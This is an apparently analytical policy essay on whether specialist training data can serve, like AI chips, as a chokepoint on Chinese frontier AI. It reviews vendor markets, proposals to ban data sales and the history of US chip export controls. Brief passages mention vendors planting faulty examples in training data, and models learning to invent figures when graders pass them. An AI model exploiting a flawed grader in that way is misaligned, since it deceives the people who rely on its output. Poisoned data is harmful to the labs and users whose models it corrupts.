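# Is training data a real chokepoint for rival frontier AI development?

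## What makes an input a chokepoint, and what data frontier models are trained on

Training data is the text, code, images and records of finished tasks that an AI model learns from. It is one of three main inputs to AI development. The others are compute, the processing power that AI chips supply, and algorithms, the methods that turn data and compute into a working model. Governments that want to slow a rival's AI have mostly targeted compute. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations. Supporters of that policy see compute as "China's principal chokepoint", as David Feith put it in June 2026 testimony.

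A month later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and some in Washington began to ask whether data needs the same treatment. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) points out that chipmakers such as Nvidia work under export controls, while almost no rule covers the US companies that make training data to order and sell it to Chinese labs. Dagher proposes extending the Data Security Program, the Justice Department rule that since April 2025 has restricted sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China and other countries of concern. China's commerce ministry has also reportedly consulted domestic AI companies about keeping their key training data in the country.

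The opposite premise, that China has an advantage in data, is also common. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, lists data with manufacturing and skilled people as Chinese advantages, and compute among the few inputs left to restrict. Both views can be right because "data" includes both a copy of the public web and a simulated consulting firm that former consultants spent days building.

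Among American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models, and Meta and xAI also train large ones. In China, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), ByteDance (which owns TikTok) and Tencent (which runs WeChat) are internet groups with hundreds of millions of users. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models) are younger Chinese companies that mainly build AI. Moonshot acknowledges in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Data vendors such as Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Scale AI sell to labs in the United States, and several also sell to labs in China.

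### Five tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that passes five tests, each of them a matter of degree.

1. **Need.** Without the input the rival fails to reach its goal, or reaches it much later or at much greater cost.
2. **Few suppliers.** A handful of companies or countries control the supply, so one government, or a few that cooperate, can act on it.
3. **Denial.** Suppliers can refuse one buyer while they serve others, and the buyer cannot easily get the same thing through a third party.
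4. **Detection and measurement.** An outsider can see who has the input and count how much of it they use.
5. **Slow replacement.** Making the input at home, or finding a substitute, takes the rival long enough to matter. Leading AI models succeed one another within months, so even a year is long.

The tests for suppliers, denial and detection restate four properties that make chips governable according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024): detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. Those properties determine whether a government can deny an input to a rival, while need and replacement time determine how much the denial hurts. An input can be essential but impossible to deny. Every AI lab needs good training algorithms, for example, but once a researcher publishes one, no supplier can withhold it.

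### Why data starts at a disadvantage

A chip is a physical object, so anyone who wants to use it must either hold it or rent time on it from a holder who can cut them off. Capacity that one lab is using is unavailable to other labs. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

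Data is much less bulky. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, has put the full training data for the language model Olmo 3 online. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates that the text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes up 23.7 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The data for all the later fine-tuning takes up 180 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Copying either costs almost nothing, and no power meter or satellite would detect it.

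Economists call a good like this non-rival, which means that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, compare it with a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time, which one user consumes. In their simplest model a firm's output is

Y = D^η × L

where L is the firm's labour, D is the data it can use, and η measures how much data matters. An economy has to divide its workers among its firms, but every firm can use the same D at the same time.

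When chips are short, every chip sold to ByteDance is one an American lab does without, so restricting exports helps American labs directly. Selling ByteDance a dataset doesn't take it away from the American lab that has it, so the case for withholding data rests entirely on what the rival would gain. Vendors also have a commercial incentive to sell to more buyers, because selling a finished dataset a second time adds hardly any cost.

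A leak is also permanent. A smuggled chip does the work of one chip until it breaks, but every lab in a country can use a leaked dataset indefinitely, and no authority can recall it. The US government faced this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

The disadvantage is smaller than it first looks, for two reasons. First, owners can keep data secret. Jones and Tonetti note that companies can encrypt data and monitor large collections of it, and that car makers keep their driving records to themselves even though the idea of machine learning is public. Firms may even hoard data for fear that a competitor will use it against them. Second, rivals can copy only data that already exists. Dagher describes labs ordering new data from their vendors each time an experiment reveals something the model still cannot do. A government can forbid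 these new orders, even though it cannot recall data already delivered. How much that matters depends on how fast old data loses its value and on who else could fill the orders.

### What each stage of training consumes

Developers build a frontier model in stages, and each stage uses a different kind of data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seldom publish how much data they use, so the best figures come from companies that release their models openly.

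During pretraining, the model reads text and predicts each next token, which is about three quarters of an English word. A program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, to make its next prediction slightly better. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion English words. Nvidia reports 25 trillion tokens in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and 20 trillion in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and Moonshot reports 15.5 trillion in *Kimi K2* (2025). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report a lower figure, up to 5.9 trillion, in *Olmo 3* (2025).

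Most of this text is free for anyone to collect. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, crawled web pages, some of them synthetic, made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. Much of the rest was code from GitHub, mathematics, Wikipedia, academic papers, legal texts, Reddit posts and material in eleven languages other than English. Labs' corpora differ largely in how the text is selected. DeepSeek removes template pages that programs have generated in bulk, because models trained on too much machine-made text can deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. Many labs then add a shorter training run on richer material. For Olmo 3, this "midtraining" used 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics, questions with answers, and worked reasoning.

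Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model learns to imitate good responses to example requests. These examples generally come either from people, often specialists recruited by a data vendor, or from a stronger model. Nvidia used around 10 million examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the German company Aleph Alpha reports 22 million for its Kolibri model. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a project that trains groups of AI agents to work together, fine-tuned one of Nvidia's open models on only 38,374 examples, about 15,600 tokens each, to avoid biasing it before the next stage. All of these examples came from GLM-5.2, a model by Z.ai, rather than from human experts.

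In the last major stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This happens in an RL environment, a simulated workplace or program with tasks, tools and an automatic grader. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an environment in which Nvidia's model searches companies' filings with the US securities regulator, reads the documents, and submits an answer with its sources. Nvidia had the model make 16 attempts at each task, limiting each attempt to 80,000 tokens at first and 128,000 later. The model therefore writes nearly all the text in this stage, using the lab's compute. Outsiders can supply only the tasks, tools and graders, which data vendors sell and labs also build for themselves.

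Some labs are further reducing the share of training data that comes from people. When no program can check an answer, as with an essay, developers used to pay people to rate large numbers of responses. For V4, DeepSeek instead wrote scoring guides and trained the model to act as its own judge, and says it needed only a small, varied set of human ratings. It then merged more than ten specialist versions of the model into one by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek was distilling its own models, while the dispute between Washington and Beijing is about distilling models that belong to someone else.

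The stages after pretraining and midtraining use a small share of the training tokens, but they are where a model learns to reason at length, use tools and finish a job. They are also the stages for which labs pay other companies for data. For Olmo 3, they used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, although they took 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed to train the larger version.

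Labs therefore draw on four sources, and whether training data is a chokepoint depends on the source. *Public text* is used for pretraining. *Synthetic data*, which models or programs produce, is now used at every stage of training. *Outputs of foreign models* serve mainly as fine-tuning examples and as a substitute for human experts. *Specialist data* includes environments and demonstrations that vendors make to order, as well as records held by institutions in a particular field, such as pathogen genomes, chip designs or battlefield video.

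The categories overlap, and some American developers also train on data generated by Chinese models. Nvidia used Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, to write many of the legal exercises for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The resulting synthetic data drew largely on public court records. When Nvidia mixed the legal datasets into the last 100 billion tokens of training for a smaller model, the average score on a set of legal tests rose from 64.6 to 74.7.

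### How data, compute and algorithms stand in for one another

A rule of thumb connects the inputs. The number of arithmetic operations in pretraining is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it reads. A lab with a fixed supply of chips has a fixed C. It can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Better algorithms and cleaner data raise what the lab gets for the same C.

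DeepSeek's V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, uses 13 billion parameters per token, against 37 billion for the earlier V3.2, so it needs about a third as much compute per training token. Before any fine-tuning, it still beat V3.2 on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek ran. DeepSeek attributes this to a better architecture, refined data and improved training methods, but doesn't say how much each contributed. V4-Flash did worse on some benchmarks, including a coding one where it scored 56.8 against V3.2's 63.9.

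V4-Flash and V4-Pro share a design and were trained on almost the same amount of text, 32 and 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations and V4-Pro about 9.7 × 10^24, nearly four times as many. On a test of short factual questions, V4-Flash scored 30.1 and V4-Pro 55.2. Better recipes let DeepSeek match an older model with less compute, but they did not make up for V4-Flash's smaller size and compute on this test.

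Other developers report similar exchanges. The Korean company SK Telecom trained its latest model on about 8.5 trillion tokens, fewer than it used for the predecessor, and its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes gains of more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. SK Telecom credits a smaller, better mixture of data, although it also changed the architecture. Moonshot reports that scaling efficiency, roughly what a given amount of training compute achieves, improved about 2.5 times from Kimi K2 to K3 through new architecture and refined data together.

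Results like these show why data is hard to measure for regulation. A regulator can limit chips by operations per second, but a limit in tokens would give more weight to a trillion tokens of scraped advertising than to a few thousand expertly graded tasks.

A control on one input pushes a rival to rely more on the others. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) expects China to respond to chip controls by investing in algorithms that need less compute. A data control would instead make a rival use more compute. Dagher argues that if Chinese labs could no longer buy from American vendors, they would have to spend their own scarce compute and labour making the same material. On that reasoning, a data restriction works partly by using up a rival's chip capacity, and it does the most harm when the rival is already short of chips.

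## The case that training data can be a chokepoint

### How the advantage in data moved

In the late 2010s the common view was that China led in data. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, made the best-known case for this in *AI Superpowers* (2018). China had more internet users than any other country, and they paid bills, ordered meals and hailed rides through a few large apps, whose owners kept the records. AI products of that period mostly did one narrow job, such as recommending a video or matching a face, and they improved with more examples, so a company with more users tended to have a better product.

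The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University questioned this view in *Messier than Oil*, a 2020 brief on military AI. Data is useful for particular tasks, so a lead in consumer records need not carry over to the armed forces. Mobile payment records, for example, can't be used to train a system to recognise submarines.

The older view is still current in Washington. In April 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held a hearing on China's "strategy for data dominance" (*Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026). Staheli (2026) testified that China has a "structural data advantage" in facial recognition, crowd analysis, vehicle and drone tracking, and consumer profiling. Chinese AI companies can draw on data that the state collects and on records from apps, payments and deliveries. Cameras and apps gather the data in all these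 fields as people go about their day.

Language models made a large user base matter less, because labs could pretrain on text from the public web, which Chinese and American companies could both collect. Labs then began to build agents, models that use software tools to carry out work in many steps, and the web has little data for training them. A finished spreadsheet may be online, but the steps that produced it usually aren't, and neither is a program that can check whether a new one is right, so someone has to build the task, the tools and the grader. Recorded Future (2025), a US threat-intelligence company, judged that the United States probably held the advantage in high-quality training data, but that this advantage was increasingly contested.

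### Dagher's argument

Dagher, who studies law and AI policy at Yale, concludes from this shift that the United States should stop its data vendors from selling to Chinese AI companies. The argument needs six premises, and Dagher takes the last one for granted.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Progress now depends on data that people build to order. | Empirical | "Is public text scarce for a rival lab?" and "Can synthetic data make up for missing human data?" |
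| 2. A few US companies make most of this data. | Empirical | "Can rivals replace the specialist data they buy from US companies?" |
| 3. A lab gains an edge from data that its competitors lack. | Empirical | "Can rivals replace the specialist data they buy from US companies?" |
| 4. Chinese labs could copy it only by spending scarce compute and skilled labour. | Empirical | The same section, and "How much do rivals gain from the outputs of foreign models?" |
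| 5. The US government can stop the sales. | Empirical and legal | "Could data controls be enforced, and how do they compare with chip controls?" |
| 6. Slowing Chinese labs is worth what it costs. | A judgement about national interest | None |

Most of the evidence for premise 1 is about spending. Dagher says labs pay billions of dollars a year for environments, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that a faithful copy of a Slack-style workplace costs around $300,000. American labs would be unlikely to pay that much for something they could scrape. Their spending doesn't show how much Chinese labs depend on the same vendors, though. Dagher's evidence for that dependence comes from industry analysts, who wrote in January 2026 that environments from Surge played "a huge part" in the gains of two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. The analysts were judging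 from outside and had not compared the same model trained with and without the environments.

On premise 2, Dagher cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market, and attributes their position to know-how. For one recent set of tests, Mercor had 256 professionals, with almost 13 years' experience on average, spend five to ten days building simulated firms. If all of them worked throughout, that comes to between 1,280 and 2,560 days of work, or roughly five to ten years for one person. Any large Chinese lab could pay for that, but it might not be able to run such a project well. After interviewing 18 practitioners, Epoch AI concluded that finding experts is not especially hard but "managing them and doing quality control is hard".

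Quality matters because a model picks up its grader's mistakes. If a grader passes financial reports with invented figures, the model learns to invent figures, and the lab may have to discard the training run. A lab that has found a reliable vendor is therefore slow to leave it.

Prices indicate roughly how much labs value having data to themselves (premise 3). An environment costs four to five times as much if the vendor agrees to sell it to nobody else. Part of that premium compensates the vendor for lost sales, but a lab would pay it only if exclusivity were worth at least that much to the lab. These exclusive deals also show that vendors can withhold a product from other buyers.

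Exclusivity limits what a government ban would add, however. A lab that pays for exclusive use of an environment has already kept it from Moonshot and Alibaba, as well as from its American competitors. A ban would affect only the environments that vendors sell to several labs and the custom work they do for Chinese labs.

Premise 4 rests on vendors' use of frontier models to generate material and judge other models' attempts, which takes compute as well as experts. Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company spends more on tokens than on its employees, although that comparison may leave out the contractors who do much of the expert work.

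Dagher also cites evidence that Chinese labs have few domestic alternatives. A co-founder of Z.ai complained in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that China's high-quality data is "fragmented and scattered". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one.

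Chinese labs may be able to make the data themselves even without a data industry. According to one person's informal notes, *The data industry is still immature*, the labs find the data on sale poor and usually prefer to build their own environments, and ByteDance and Alibaba have internal annotation teams to help. The notes are weak evidence, but they suggest another plausible explanation for what Lambert saw. If that explanation is right, a ban would hurt less than Dagher expects.

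Dagher also cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Chinese labs make up for their weak data industry by harvesting the outputs of American models, which saves them compute. The finding supports Dagher's claim that good data is costly to make. But labs might also use harvesting to get around a ban on sales, so a ban would achieve much less unless American companies also prevented harvesting.

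Dagher borrows the phrase "a national strategic asset" from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan uses it in a passage on scientific datasets, which warns that America's adversaries have raced ahead. In that field, at least, the White House was closer to the older view.

### Allies and their interests

A year before Dagher, Rachel Hovde, policy director at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that data vendors were a matter of national security. The white paper, *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (2025), was written for the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Hovde expected data from experts to become more valuable as models learned to reason. Vendors also work so closely with labs that they learn which capabilities a lab is trying to improve.

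Hovde worried mainly about Chinese influence over the vendors that supply American labs. A Chinese investor in an American vendor might gain access to its datasets and to the labs' trade secrets. If American labs depended on vendors under a rival's control, those vendors could plant faulty examples in the training data or cut off the supply. Hovde's main proposal was mandatory government review of foreign investment in vendors. The white paper's recommendations on sales to China are much more cautious than Dagher's. It recommends that officials get to know the vendors and assess whether new export controls on the vendors' software are needed.

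Hovde also feared that Chinese vendors might come to dominate the world market, and Dagher's proposal could make that more likely. Hovde expects the most successful vendors to pull further ahead, because they can invest more and negotiate partnerships that bring in more data. If American vendors had to stop selling to Chinese labs, Chinese vendors would pick up some of the business, along with the repeated orders and corrections from which, by Dagher's account, American vendors learned their trade.

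The market for this data is modest. Hovde estimated that each leading lab spends about $1 billion a year on data, while the top six Chinese labs reportedly pay US data companies about $500 million combined. Either Chinese labs have come close to the frontier with much less of this kind of data, or they get much of it elsewhere.

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has proposed a narrower measure than Dagher's. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, reports that McCaul demands vendors choose between US government contracts and Chinese clients that the Pentagon has designated as military companies. Vendors could presumably keep their other Chinese customers. McCaul objects to spending billions to protect American technology while companies sell the country's "best human expertise" to firms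 with ties to the Chinese military.

McCaul's approach would need less new law than a general ban, but it would influence only vendors that value government work more than Chinese work. For some, that would be an easy choice. One US vendor earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China, according to People's Daily's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), a commentary from the state-run *Global Times*. The commentator warns that American restrictions have only strengthened China's resolve to become self-reliant, though Beijing has an obvious interest in keeping the sales going. But the commentator also accepts part of Dagher's case, describing American companies as suppliers of "high-end, expert-level" data work and Chinese companies as suppliers of cheap basic labelling and local-language material.

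Congress has moved towards McCaul's view without adopting it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Under one heading, the committees complained that Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones. Pairing these complaints makes sense if labs can substitute one source for the other. The committees recommended that Congress examine the vendors' sales, which is well short of a ban.

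In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) welcomed that recommendation on behalf of Scale AI. Scale doesn't train models for Chinese labs or sell them data, and Fenkell says it has turned down revenue as a result. Fenkell adds a reason that Dagher doesn't give, which is that training data reflects the priorities of the lab that ordered it. A Chinese lab that obtained the data could therefore see where American AI is heading, even if it never trained on it.

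Fenkell wants every data supplier to the US military to serve only the United States and its allies and partners. That rule would suit Scale, which has worked on national security since 2020, while four competitors (Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and the smaller AfterQuery) reportedly sell to Chinese labs. Those competitors would have to give up either Chinese or Pentagon money, and the rule would cost Scale nothing. It could also help Scale regain lost business. Hovde writes that when Meta bought 49% of the company for $14 billion in 2025, some of Scale's customers doubted its neutrality and looked for other vendors. None of this makes Fenkell wrong, but Scale has a commercial interest in telling the Pentagon that training data is precious.

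### Scarce is not the same as controllable

Academic proposals to govern AI through data came before the dispute over Chinese customers. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Jason Hausenloy, Duncan McClements and Madhavendra Thakur, sets out several. They include requiring vendors to check who their customers are, and requiring developers and vendors to report on their datasets. Data owners could also plant canary tokens, unusual strings of text that a model may later reproduce, to reveal that someone had trained on the data without permission.

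Hausenloy and co-authors wanted to reduce the dangers of advanced models in general, which is easier than holding back one country. A reporting rule is useful if most companies obey it, but a single leaked copy can defeat an attempt to keep a dataset from a rival. Even so, they conceded that data is hard to govern because it is easy to copy, often hard to keep from others, and increasingly possible to synthesise.

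The first reply to Dagher starts from the same concession that an input can be scarce and expensive without being controllable. Dagher's evidence on prices, experts and market share bears on how much a rival needs the data, how few companies supply it and how slowly the rival could replace it. It is much weaker evidence about whether a government could deny the data to a rival or detect a sale that broke the rules.

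Dagher responds that vendors sell a service to a handful of well-known customers, who are far easier to check than the millions of people who use a chatbot. A ban would also stop new orders, which no leaked dataset can replace.

The vendors' exclusive contracts offer only limited reassurance that a ban would hold, because the incentives would differ. A lab that has paid four times the usual price for exclusivity has a strong reason to watch for resale. Under a ban, the vendor loses money by complying, the Chinese lab still wants the data, and a middleman in a third country can earn a fee by concealing the link between them. Dagher proposes making vendors liable for ignoring obvious signs of such arrangements and paying whistleblowers to report them.

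Dagher also accepts that some data will reach China whatever Washington does, and argues that a rule that raises Beijing's costs is better than no rule. The United States still withholds its best chips from export despite smuggling. That may be reason enough to restrict data sales, but it is a weaker claim than saying data is a chokepoint, since a tariff also raises costs. If a Chinese lab had to pay more for its environments and released its next model a month late, the ban would be little more than a nuisance. The delay would be longer only if the lab could neither build the environments itself nor order them from vendors outside the United States, and Hovde already saw Indian companies as well placed to meet the growing demand for specialist data.

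## The case that compute is the chokepoint

A Chinese lab that lost its American data vendors could hire its own experts or try vendors in India, but it has no comparable substitute for Nvidia's best chips. This difference is the main argument for concentrating on compute.

Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, names talent, capital, energy, data and compute as factors that will decide the AI contest with China in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Feith grants that China is strong in many of them but expects compute to be decisive. The American Action Forum, which counts data among China's advantages, takes a similar view. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, goes further. It describes compute as China's "binding constraint", meaning that the shortage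 of compute is what holds progress back and more money or engineers would help much less.

The three say little about data, and none separates the consumer records that China has in abundance from the custom-made environments that Dagher wants to withhold. Their case therefore depends on their evidence about chips.

### What makes chips controllable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and 17 co-authors, gives the fullest account of why governments can control compute. They rated the inputs to AI on the four properties that the tests for suppliers, denial and detection are based on.

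| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Concentration of the supply chain | High | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements from February 2024. The "low" rating for concentration in data fits the open web and the labelling industry of the time, which sent much of its work to low-wage countries. If Dagher is right that four US companies hold three quarters of the market for specialist data, the rating is out of date for that market.

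The high rating for chips rests on a supply chain that depends on one or a few companies at several steps. A company such as Nvidia designs the processor with specialised software, and Sastry and co-authors put Nvidia's share of data-centre chip design at more than 90%. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. As an example of the difficulty, CSIS notes that less than 1% of the energy from the light source reaches the silicon.

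The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. FDD lists lithography tools, high-bandwidth memory and advanced design software as inputs that China still could not reliably produce at home in September 2025.

No single government controls the supply of chipmaking equipment. In 2024, the United States accounted for 41% of the value added in that industry, Europe for 24% and Japan for 24%, according to a count cited by the American Action Forum. Washington therefore needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to restrict sales, and Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China enormous volumes of equipment. Specialist data doesn't have this weakness if Dagher is right that its main vendors are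 all American.

Denying a rival chips is easier than denying it data, because whoever holds the chips can cut a user off. Even a hacker who breaks into a data centre loses access once the operator notices.

Chips are also easier to count and find than data. Sastry and co-authors cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class in 2023. But finding a data centre doesn't show which model is training inside it. CSIS also suggests that China could hide large clusters at sites such as aluminium smelters, where their electricity use would not stand out.

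There is strong evidence that lithography machines take a long time to replace. The United States and the Netherlands have cooperated since 2019 to keep EUV machines out of China, and Feith credits this with stopping China from making leading chips at scale. Beijing was already trying to build its own chip industry. FDD dates the national chip fund to 2014, so more than a decade of state funding has not yet given China a way around ASML.

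### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The US government has rewritten its chip export rules almost every year, often to close a gap companies had found in the last version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first broad restrictions in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip links that fell just inside the limits. CSIS counts 790,000 of these chips in China, which companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance bought before BIS banned exports of the chips in 2023.

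The 2023 tightening also covered purchases through foreign subsidiaries. Since November of that year, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and, for the first time, controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

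Policy on selling Nvidia's weaker chips to China changed repeatedly in 2025. The administration blocked the H20, which Nvidia had made for China, in April and allowed it again in July. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, which was one generation behind the Blackwell chips that were then Nvidia's best. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20.

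BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that decision into a rule in January. Until then BIS had started from a presumption that it would refuse a licence for such chips. It now judges each application on its merits, subject to conditions that Tang and Tran describe:

- The exporter certifies that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers.
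- Total shipments of a chip to China stay below half of the shipments to US customers.
- The Chinese buyer identifies its users and keeps unauthorised ones from logging in remotely.
- The chips pass through a laboratory in the United States for testing, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

Researchers estimated that the rule would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. Feith says none had arrived by April. Tang and Tran report that Beijing was approving imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought a minimum number of domestic chips.

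The diffusion rule had absorbed the 2023 requirement about company headquarters, so when the administration stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could argue that the requirement had lapsed too. Feith says Chinese companies apparently used this gap for months to buy Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the requirement was older than the diffusion rule and still applied (BIS, 2026).

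Chinese labs could still train models on rented chips in foreign data centres, because export law deals mainly with goods that cross borders. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring cloud services under export control, but in June Feith was still urging the Senate to pass it. The administration then acted without new legislation. On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments, and it took effect four days later.

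The rule controls chip shipments rather than rental contracts. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply Chinese companies with computing power above 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, a small fraction of a frontier training cluster. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

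The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. The main controls that bear on Chinese buyers now stand as follows.

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell and other leading chips | Licence needed for companies with Chinese headquarters, anywhere in the world |
| H200 and similar chips | Case-by-case licences under the January 2026 conditions |
| Foreign data centres with Chinese customers | Licence needed above the threshold; BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 |
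| Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Licence newly needed, with an exemption for companies based in the United States |
| Weights of advanced models | No longer a controlled category |
| Majority-owned affiliates of blacklisted companies | Not automatically blacklisted |

The last row is the result of a truce. In September 2025, BIS wrote a rule that would have extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. Feith says the administration suspended the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

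The repeal of the weights control is also relevant to data, because weights, like datasets, are easy to copy and hard to trace. The administration has found it easier to restrict a service. In 2026 it limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which customers reach through servers that can block them. Dagher relies on the same distinction between copyable files and services when arguing that vendors sell a continuing service and could be made to stop.

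### How large the gap in compute is

Feith testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. The figures come from an analysis that Chris McGuire published at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, went on sale three months before Feith testified and still lagged the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

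Weaker chips matter less if a country can make enough of them. A lab could connect eight Huawei chips in place of one from Nvidia and accept the larger electricity bill, and energy is one of China's strengths. FDD objects that Huawei's chips also have slower memory, weaker links to one another and immature software, which all hinder large clusters. But the number of chips China has and can make matters more. Three estimates are in circulation, and they measure different things.

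| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | AI chips in place at the end of 2025, regardless of power | 14.3 million | 4.6 million |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | New chips made in 2026, converted to Nvidia B300s | 6.89 million | 62,000 to 160,000 (Huawei) |
| Stanford's AI Index, cited by the American Action Forum | Worldwide computing capacity at the end of 2025, by the company behind the chip | 96% | A small share (Huawei) |

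The United States leads about three to one by the first estimate and somewhere between 43 and 111 to one by the second. The estimates differ largely because more than half of the Chinese chips in the CSIS count are Nvidia products designed for the Chinese market. The production estimate includes only Huawei's output and adjusts for power, so it is a better guide to what China could do if imports stopped than to what Chinese labs have today. The American figure also overstates what American labs get, since Nvidia sells to customers around the world.

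The CSIS projection may overstate China's compute because it assumed 1.9 million H20 and B20 chips would reach the country over 2024 and 2025, and the administration blocked the H20 for part of that period. But it also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which may provide a third of China's compute according to the estimate Feith cites.

The Stanford shares need the most care because they count Nvidia's chips as American even after they are sold abroad, so an H20 in a ByteDance data centre adds to the US share. The American Action Forum takes the shares to mean that US firms control most of the world's compute, but Nvidia accounts for 67 of the 96 percentage points and sells most of its chips.

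National totals may not be the right comparison. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the best American training run. When CSIS made its estimates, the largest American cluster, built by xAI in Memphis, had about 100,000 chips. CSIS thought China could match that and probably build clusters several times larger. It expected the shortage to become decisive only towards 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions of chips and a mixture of smuggled, downgraded and domestic ones would no longer be enough. If that timetable is right, a strong Chinese model in 2026 doesn't refute the case for chip controls, but Washington also has little reason to expect a large lead before then.

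### Whether the shortage holds Chinese labs back

According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions. FDD reports Chinese founders saying that export controls hold them back more than a lack of money or engineers does. These executives and founders have reasons to complain, because a chip shortage excuses a disappointing model and supports requests for subsidies in Beijing or looser rules in Washington.

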